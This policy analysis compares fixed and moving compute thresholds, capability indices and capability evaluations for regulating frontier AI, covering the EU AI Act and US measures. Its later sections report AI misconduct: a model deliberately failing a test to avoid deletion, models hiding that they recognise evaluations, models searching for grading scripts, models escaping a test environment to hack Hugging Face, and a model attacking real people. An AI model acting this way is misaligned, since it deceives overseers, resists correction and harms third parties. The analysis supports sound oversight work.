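Regulators could let a threshold move with the most advanced models instead of fixing it at one number. They could set it at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far, or at the test scores of a chosen model. Either design can keep the number of covered models manageable, but neither measures whether those models are dangerous. Under both, a dangerous model stops being covered once the most advanced models are far enough ahead of it.

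### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold has a simple formula:

T = M / 10^d

M is the training compute of the largest run so far, and d is how far the threshold is below M, in orders of magnitude. If M is 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and d is 1, the threshold is a tenth of M, or 5×10^25 FLOP. It would be 1.6×10^26 FLOP if d were 0.5, and 1.6×10^25 if d were 1.5.

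*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how a moving threshold could work. Every three months, the regulator would find the largest existing model. The rule would then apply to any model trained in the next three months that came within one order of magnitude of it or exceeded it. Developers would know the threshold for the whole period.

A threshold could also be set by rank. Epoch AI classes a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A legal rule like this would control the regulator's workload more directly, but developers couldn't tell whether it applied to them without knowing how much compute their rivals had used.

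### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above fixed and frontier-connected thresholds through 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, with 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because its entries were probably incomplete.

They began with the growth of all compute used for AI. The database suggested 6.3-fold a year, and another forecast suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to uses such as running models and research experiments.

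Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models. They assumed that the largest run would take between 5 and 50 percent of the year's total in most cases. GPT-3, for example, took 46 percent in 2020. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute used 90 percent of the total, and those trained with between a hundredth and a tenth used 8.6 percent. For each size group, a program drew models at random until the group's compute was used up. It ran 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain assumptions.

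The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within one order of magnitude of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

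The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first two columns are running totals and the last counts only one year's models. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, roughly three times the 15 near the frontier. If models stayed covered after the threshold rose past them, the frontier-connected rule would also accumulate about 60 models over the four years.

The stable count in the last column follows largely from the method. Suppose that models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total, which is the middle of Kumar and Manning's range. The number of models within d orders of magnitude of the largest run is then roughly:

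n = 2.3 × d / s

Here s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. Total compute cancels out, so growth alone doesn't change the count. When d is 1, a share of 16 percent, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, gives about 15 models, while 5 percent gives 46 and 50 percent gives 5. The count therefore stays stable only if the industry's concentration doesn't change much.

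The count varied more in past years than it does in the forecast. The database has 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning regard it as considerable evidence for the forecasts that all of these counts fall within their method's intervals. The evidence is weaker than that, because the intervals are wide (5 to 34 for 2021) and they had used the same years to build the method. They estimate 31 models for 2024, twice the usual number, because the year's largest model was only 3.8×10^25 FLOP. When the largest models stop growing for a time, more developers catch up and the rule covers more of them.

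Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also forecasts that fixed thresholds will cover a rapidly growing number of models. Its median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP is about 80 at the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47, and more than 200 at the start of 2030. Epoch AI is less confident that the number of models near the frontier will be stable. In its scenarios for 2030, the number of models using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute ranges from 3 to 56 a year, with a median of 11.

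Both forecasts count only notable models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. This matters little for a threshold near the frontier, but as the frontier moves past a fixed threshold, the forecasts count too few of the models above it. On the other hand, some of the counted models would be outside the European rules, for example because their developers don't offer them in Europe.

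### The models counted so far

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and it could not rule out another 22. These counts fit Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025, but they are too early to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. Forecasts of how many models will pass the threshold can be extremely uncertain. A projection by Erben and colleagues ran from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

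Going by the list, a frontier-connected threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's training compute would have risen about ninefold when Grok-3 came out in February 2025. The largest model on the list before then was Gemini Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5×10^24. Grok-3's estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP would have raised it to 4.6×10^25.

Of the 25 models with a compute estimate, six reach that higher threshold. Three of them (Gemini Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth) are above it by less than 15 percent, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are below it by less than 20 percent. An error of that size in the figure for Grok-3 alone could move several models across the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates are often less accurate than this. When it infers compute from test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

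### The aim of covering the top 10 to 20

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They advise raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's median projections are that about 17 new models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 23 in 2027, so that threshold would soon need raising too. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep the number of covered models within the 10 to 20 target for longer.

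Erben and colleagues list such a threshold among their options but raise three objections to it.

The first objection is that developers cannot plan, because a training run typically takes two to six months and the threshold could move in that time. However, the largest run so far can only grow, so a developer that starts below the threshold will stay below it unless it uses more compute than planned or the regulator corrects an earlier figure. A developer is more likely to prepare for duties that no longer apply when training ends. That wastes money but endangers nobody, and the regulator could reduce the waste by publishing its forecasts.

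The leading companies could also influence the threshold through what they disclose. Suppose the largest known run is 5×10^26 FLOP and one company has secretly completed a run of 2×10^27. If it says nothing, the threshold stays at 5×10^25 and its smaller rivals remain covered. If it announces the run, the threshold rises to 2×10^26, and many of those rivals are no longer covered, nor are the company's own older models. An exaggerated announcement would have the same effect. This is a practical worry while the leading developers keep such figures private, because a treaty would have to rely on a figure supplied by the company with the most to gain from changing it.

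Erben and colleagues suggest that basing the threshold on the trend across several frontier models would be more robust than basing it on a single run. The median of the five largest estimates on Epoch AI's list is 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about a seventh of Grok-3's figure. One false report would change the median much less than it would change the largest estimate. But a tenth of the median is 6.4×10^24 FLOP, which is below the current European threshold, so the regulator would need a larger fraction to avoid covering nearly every model.

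The most serious objection to a moving threshold is that it still misses gains in efficiency. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 6.4×10^25 FLOP, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, an estimated 3.4×10^25. A threshold at a tenth of Grok-3's compute would probably have covered GPT-4.5 and missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, at 2.22 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also cites Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more compute than most of the best models of its time but did not clearly outperform them. Epoch AI lists gains from reasoning training, distillation and tools as problems for compute-based policies, and these gains affect moving thresholds as well as fixed ones.

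A threshold that moves with the frontier can decide which models need reports or tests, but it can't set a lasting limit on how large they become. If a treaty bars any run above a tenth of the largest so far, no new run can become the largest, so the ceiling never moves. If the ceiling is instead twice the largest run, every developer that reaches it doubles the limit for the next one.

### Comparing models with a reference model

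If regulators measured capability directly, the efficiency problem would disappear, but they would still not be measuring risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, treats this as a separate problem.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a way to do this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A regulator chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high on a set of tests counts as having high-impact capabilities. They propose six tests and demonstrate the method with four of them on 33 models:

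- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each.
- GPQA-diamond has difficult questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

To combine the results, they used principal component analysis, as Ruan and colleagues had done, after subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its spread. The main combination accounted for 69 percent of the variation between models, somewhat less than in the earlier study. After conversion back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

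score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

P, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order.

For illustration, they chose GPT-4o as the reference model, which puts the line at 0.99. The next table works through an invented model.

| Test | Weight | Model's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.70 | 2.29 |
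| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 2.63 |

This model is far above the line, between OpenAI's o1-mini (2.53) and o1-preview (2.79).

The index and the compute threshold classify some models differently. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, above GPT-4o, although Epoch AI puts its training compute at 7.9×10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used almost five times as much compute but scored 0.52. The index probably classifies both models better if the aim is to find the most capable ones.

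Results near the line are fragile. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it level with GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors to the scores and removing tests or models, and the order changed little. But a borderline model could still fall on either side of the line.

A badly run test can also make a strong model look weak. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last, with a score of −2.66, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57 percent. That figure is almost certainly wrong, and may be one that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated statistically to fill in a missing result. They present the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures, and say a real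 version would need to be much more rigorous.

### Saturated tests and six-month updates

A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90, and no later model could score higher, however capable. The index stops separating strong models well before that point. A model that gets 97 percent on every test scores 4.60 and one that gets 99 percent scores 4.80, even if the second can do far more difficult work.

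This would do no harm if the line stayed at GPT-4o, since every stronger model would still score above 0.99, but it becomes a problem if the line moves. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Even o1's preview version scored 2.79, so moving the line there would put it almost halfway between GPT-4o's score and a perfect one. Only one other model in the sample, o3-mini, would still be covered.

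They therefore recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the instructions for running the tests every six months. The regulator replaces a test when it is saturated, meaning that the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum. New tests change the scale, so the regulator has to run the reference model on them too. If the reference model is closed, its developer has to keep it available.

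The index also provides no basis for choosing its reference model, though the formula is easy to apply once one is chosen. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the line should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest, and they leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority.

### Deliberate underperformance

A developer could train its model to do badly on the tests, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical checks or whistleblowers to expose violations. They would specify how to run each test. If the regulator got a better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers would take a low score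 to mean a poor product.

The further a model is above the threshold, the more its developer would have to cheat to get it under. Qwen2.5-72B could have dropped to GPT-4o's level by losing 3.5 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. The hypothetical model with 2.63 would have to lose 50 points on that test, which would be hard to explain.

However, the proposed plan for saving money makes evasion easier. Every model would take MMLU-Pro first, and any that scored below 65 percent would be excused. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cutoffs of 40 and 45 percent, before the more expensive tests. With these illustrative cutoffs, the invented model could avoid the remaining tests by lowering its MMLU-Pro score from 80 to 64 percent. Under the full formula, the same drop would leave it at 2.21, still far above the line. A regulator could close this gap and keep most of the savings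 by testing a random sample of the excused models in full.

The appeal to reputation is fairly persuasive for a company that sells access to its models, but much weaker under a treaty, where a government may train a model for its own use and have no customers to impress.

### Newer capability indices

The scale that Ho and colleagues developed handles saturation better. They built it to study trends, and Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model:

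expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. If α is 3, a model one unit above the test's difficulty should score 95 percent, and a model two units above it 99.8 percent. Those scores barely separate the two models, but a harder test can separate them, and the method puts the results of both tests on the same scale. Because the models don't all have to take the same tests, a regulator could add new ones without starting the scale again.

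On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a regulator could set a frontier-connected threshold based on capability at 0.55 below the leader, which would cover models up to roughly a year behind. That might still include many models, because the leading ones are so close. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or less than five months of progress.

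The scale is least certain at the top, where the threshold would be. Few models do well on the newest tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those tests are. A single number also leaves out differences between fields. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

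A high position on the index doesn't guarantee good performance outside the tests, either. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the ECI.

### Leading models and dangerous models

A better index would still only show which models are ahead. A rule based on it would cover the leading models even if they were harmless, and would stop covering a dangerous model once newer models had overtaken it.

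The first problem could arise quickly. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in the largest training run and takes all of that run's compute, and a fixed threshold is set at a tenth of that amount. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, a developer can reach it below the threshold after about 25 months. If the threshold instead stays at a tenth of the largest run while those runs grow fivefold a year, the gap closes 15-fold a year, and a developer can reach the ability below the threshold after about 10 months. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the periods are 12 months for the fixed threshold and 7 months for the moving one. A threshold that follows the frontier therefore stops covering a given danger sooner than a fixed one, because following the frontier requires raising the threshold, while continuing to cover the danger requires lowering it.

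The year 2021 illustrates the second problem. A one-tenth rule would have covered 19 models that year, none of them trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Probably few of them could have caused the kinds of harm that governments now worry about. The rule would have covered them anyway, because some model is always at the frontier. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations repeatedly found little risk. This would help, but the threshold would then no longer depend only on the largest run.

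Defenders can reply that regulators have few experts and should assign them to the leading models, whose abilities nobody yet knows, rather than to older models that others have already studied. Regulators also learn from the leading models what smaller developers will soon be able to build. Erben and colleagues take this view. They would deal with the spread of older abilities mainly through other rules, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

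The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Open-weight models lagged closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, which gave defenders time to fix flaws after the first tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's polls also found no detectable increase from June to September in the share of US adults who experienced cyber incidents. But the polls ended before Epoch AI reported on GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, and a survey of individuals could miss attacks on companies.

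The reply falls short because followers may release their models with fewer controls than the leaders did. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM 5.3 and remove its restrictions. An ability that regulators already understand may therefore become more dangerous when a follower acquires it, which is when a rule aimed only at new abilities would lead regulators to scrutinize it least. Studying the leaders early is valuable if governments use the warning to prepare for the followers, but a treaty whose only rule is a moving threshold gives governments no power over those followers.

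A regulator could avoid this by using two thresholds. The first would move with the frontier and select new models for study. Whenever a study found a dangerous ability, the regulator would set a second threshold at that model's level and leave it there until defenses improved. The first threshold could use compute or a general index. The second would need tests for the specific danger, because two models can score the same on general knowledge while one is much better at writing exploits.

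## Using capability evaluations with or instead of compute thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do. Regulators could use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, base the rules on test results alone, or cover any model that either exceeds the threshold or shows dangerous capabilities. Testing only models above the threshold keeps the number of tests manageable but misses dangerous models below it. Tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they take place after training, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit the model's full capabilities.

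### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute first and evaluations afterward. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only cheap or temporary duties, while a more accurate one can justify expensive and lasting ones. If a model exceeded the compute threshold, its developer would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the developer had to keep.

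They make an exception for a few precautions that are needed before test results come in, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Compute can trigger these too, as long as the developer may relax them once tests show the model is safe enough.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward the threshold, but they would test the model with the further training and tools that its users will get. They cite estimates that such additions can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Regulators could allow for future improvements by lowering the threshold by about a factor of ten. Leaving post-training out of the count was easier to defend in 2024, when post-training usually took very little compute.

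In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. They suggest that a threshold, based on compute or on a measure of impact such as the number of users, could trigger disclosure, outside assessment or the reporting of harmful incidents. They advise policymakers to prepare to replace the metric itself, as well as update the number. This is good advice for a compute threshold, because changing the number won't help if compute no longer tracks the danger.

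### Test results as the trigger

Developers' safety frameworks mostly don't use a compute filter. The company names a dangerous capability, decides how to test for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It also covers unreleased models.

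This design can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. However, the company that sets the capability threshold also runs the tests, and it can change both. Anthropic updated the two thresholds above after its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but a law would have to require someone outside the company to approve such changes.

A law would also have to say which models need testing. A company can test its own few leading models, but a regulator without a filter would have to test hundreds of mostly harmless models from many developers.

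### Either condition is enough

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), uses capability evaluations alongside a compute threshold. A model falls into the systemic-risk class if benchmarks or other suitable tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

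The Commission considers the criteria in an annex to the act when deciding on a designation. According to Heim and Koessler, these include the model's size, the amount and quality of its training data, and its number of users.

Article 52 of the act also lets the developer of a model above the threshold try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to argue that a model should be covered, so the main effect of crossing the threshold is that the developer has to argue for an exemption instead.

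Designation doesn't fully solve the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, because it depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon might still be much less capable overall than the leading models. The Commission might be able to designate it for its impact instead, but Heim and Koessler find it unclear what an equivalent impact means. Article 51 also applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a specialized protein model.

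### A worked case

Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and 20 models are above the compute threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones. A regulator that tests only those 20 does a fifth of the work and can still find up to 9 of the 10 dangerous models.

Now suppose methods improve, so that developers can build dangerous models with less compute. There are still 10 dangerous models and 20 models above the threshold, but only 4 of the dangerous models are above it, so even perfect tests of those 20 would miss the other 6.

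The expected number of dangerous models found is:

found = D × c × s

Better tests can't make up for a compute threshold that no longer captures most dangerous models, because models below the threshold aren't tested. Suppose there are ten dangerous models. When 90% of them are above the threshold, a poor test that recognizes only half of the dangerous models it is used on will find 4.5 on average. When the share above the threshold falls to 40%, a perfect test will find 4.

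The table adds two options: testing every model, and testing ten extra models from below the threshold. The imperfect tests flag 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Design | Tests | Found by perfect tests | Found by imperfect tests | False alarms from imperfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, 9 dangerous models above it | 20 | 9 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Filter, 4 dangerous models above it | 20 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
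| The same, plus 10 random models from below | 30 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus 10 well-chosen models from below | 30 | 7 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| No filter, every model tested | 100 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Testing every model finds the most dangerous ones, but more than half of the models it flags are harmless. Using a good filter before testing lowers costs and also reduces false alarms, because a larger share of the models that get tested are dangerous.

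Adding models from below the threshold helps only if the regulator chooses them well. The well-chosen ten in the table include three of the six dangerous models that the threshold misses, while ten random models would include fewer than one on average. The regulator could get useful leads from benchmark scores, incident reports, whistleblowers or scientific experts. The case for a power like the one in Article 51 is therefore strong, but its value depends on the information the regulator receives.

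### Tests come late and show only a minimum

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but an evaluator needs a trained model to test. For this reason, Heim and Koessler conclude that capability evaluations can't yet serve as the first filter. Evaluators can test unfinished versions during training, which reduces the delay. But if the first alarming result comes halfway through a run, the developer should have had strong security in place before then.

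Testing can also be dangerous. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation. With a compute threshold, a treaty can at least require a secure test environment before anyone knows how capable the model is.

The result of a capability evaluation depends on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and further training. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure doesn't show that it lacks one. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100 percent with another.

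An evaluation's result also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model can write a particular exploit in 1 percent of attempts. An evaluator who tries 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.99^100), while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. A legal test would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of further training, as well as the score that counts as dangerous.

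These conditions and the results would need regular updates. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating evaluations periodically instead of after every small change to a model. This keeps costs down, but a new tool could give the model a dangerous ability between tests.

### Models that hold back or recognize a test

A model may score badly on purpose even if its developer has not trained it to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

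A model can underperform selectively on tests only if it can recognize them, and recent models often can. IAPS cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An evaluator who relied on the model to say that it suspected a test would have missed most cases.

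UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model may not have behaved differently in all of those cases, because a model can consider the possibility without changing its behaviour.

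A lower figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. It found good evidence that it had in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests of Mythos 5.2, and in 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

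Earlier experiments suggest that awareness of being tested usually makes models look safer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models covertly misbehaved more when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internals, because a model that can deceive and recognizes tests could appear harmless until its release. With that access, evaluators can suppress the model's awareness of the test and see what changes.

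### How far this affects capability tests

The 96 percent figure comes from alignment evaluations and doesn't apply directly to capability evaluations. Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do, so a model that recognizes one can pass by behaving well during the test. Recognizing a capability evaluation doesn't help a model write an exploit it is unable to write, and a model that recognizes the test can hide an ability only by deliberately underperforming.

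A high score is good evidence of a capability, unless the model cheated. Hobbhahn describes models searching for the scripts that graded them, but evaluators can check the transcripts for this. Wrongly treating a weak model as dangerous is also usually a less serious error than missing a dangerous one. A low score is weaker evidence, because it shows a lack of ability only if the model tried.

If a task has answers that evaluators can check, they can counter a model's holding back by training it on similar tasks and rewarding success. A model that had been holding back would probably improve very quickly. This works less well when success is hard to judge or when the model also holds back during the extra training.

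Anthropic argues in its August risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and test awareness more common, than the company believes.

One incident shows that suspecting a test can also lead a model to do more than it otherwise would. During an AISI evaluation of hacking ability in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through something the target relies on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

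So this test did not understate what Mythos 5 could do, although the model often believed that the situation was artificial. So far, there is much stronger evidence that awareness of being tested distorts alignment tests than that it lowers capability scores. But a regulator that relies on low scores has to take seriously the possibility that awareness might lower them, because the scores would show little sign of a successful deception.

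### Test results between rival states

A treaty would make low scores harder to trust, because a government that wanted to keep a forbidden model would have a reason to test it badly. A rival state could ask to run the tests itself, but it would then need access to the model, which may be among the other state's most valuable secrets. The rival would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use.

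The tests may also be secret, because a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains dangerous information, and a good test of hacking may reveal which weaknesses a government knows about. If the two states published their tests, developers could train models to fail them, but if each kept its tests secret, neither could check the other's results.

A compute filter avoids some of these problems because an inspector can estimate the size of a training run from its chips and power use without learning what the model can do. States could also test models together in a data center they all trust, which some verification plans include.

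### The EU's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists this power along with requests for information, orders to reduce risks, and fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

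The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, about two per staff member. The unit could check some of the developers' own tests, but it could hardly evaluate every model thoroughly, let alone search for others below the threshold.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class received extra questions, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

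The EU still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) says that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The office now has separate channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could provide the kind of leads the worked case requires.

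### What triggered the US measures of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the US government's Executive Order 14409, uses capability tests rather than a compute threshold to determine which models it covers. President Trump signed it on 2 June, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do on classified tests of hacking ability to count as a "covered frontier model".

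Developers can ask whether a model under development meets this standard. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service links this step to advanced cyber capabilities, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says Fable was withdrawn because of security fears. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

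The order gave officials until 1 August to develop the classified tests and set the threshold. The government restricted Anthropic's models seven weeks before that deadline, so it was probably judging them individually instead of applying a finished standard.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government test of dangerous capability a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. That is fair for hacking, where the test measures the danger much more directly than compute does. But the tests in Trump's order cover only hacking. A model could be much better at helping with biological weapons without scoring any higher on those tests. Biden's compute thresholds could at least have drawn attention to such a model.

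Because the standard is unpublished, developers and the public also cannot check how the government applies it. The Center for American Progress, which is strongly critical of the Trump administration, warns in an article that a president could use secret approvals to favor one company over another. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the remaining unknowns. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

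### The bills before Congress and Anthropic's draft

The proposed federal laws still use compute or company size to decide who is covered. They differ mainly in what happens once someone is covered.

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938, is a compute filter. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal evaluation program, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. They would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. This would give evaluators the deep access that Apollo Research wants.
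- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, largely follows the definitions in recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York use 10^26 operations. The draft adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers.
- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, places companies in tiers by their revenue and spending. It has been before House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) puts the highest tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in qualifying spending.

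Under the FRONTIER Act, a company stays in its tier when its models become more efficient, which avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. But a small company could build an efficient and dangerous model without reaching the higher tiers.

The bill's emergency power depends on a model's risk instead of its size. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. The summary defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

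This standard addresses harm more directly than any test score does, but it is harder to apply. An evaluator can show that a model writes exploits, while the secretary would also have to judge how likely someone is to use them and how much damage they would cause.

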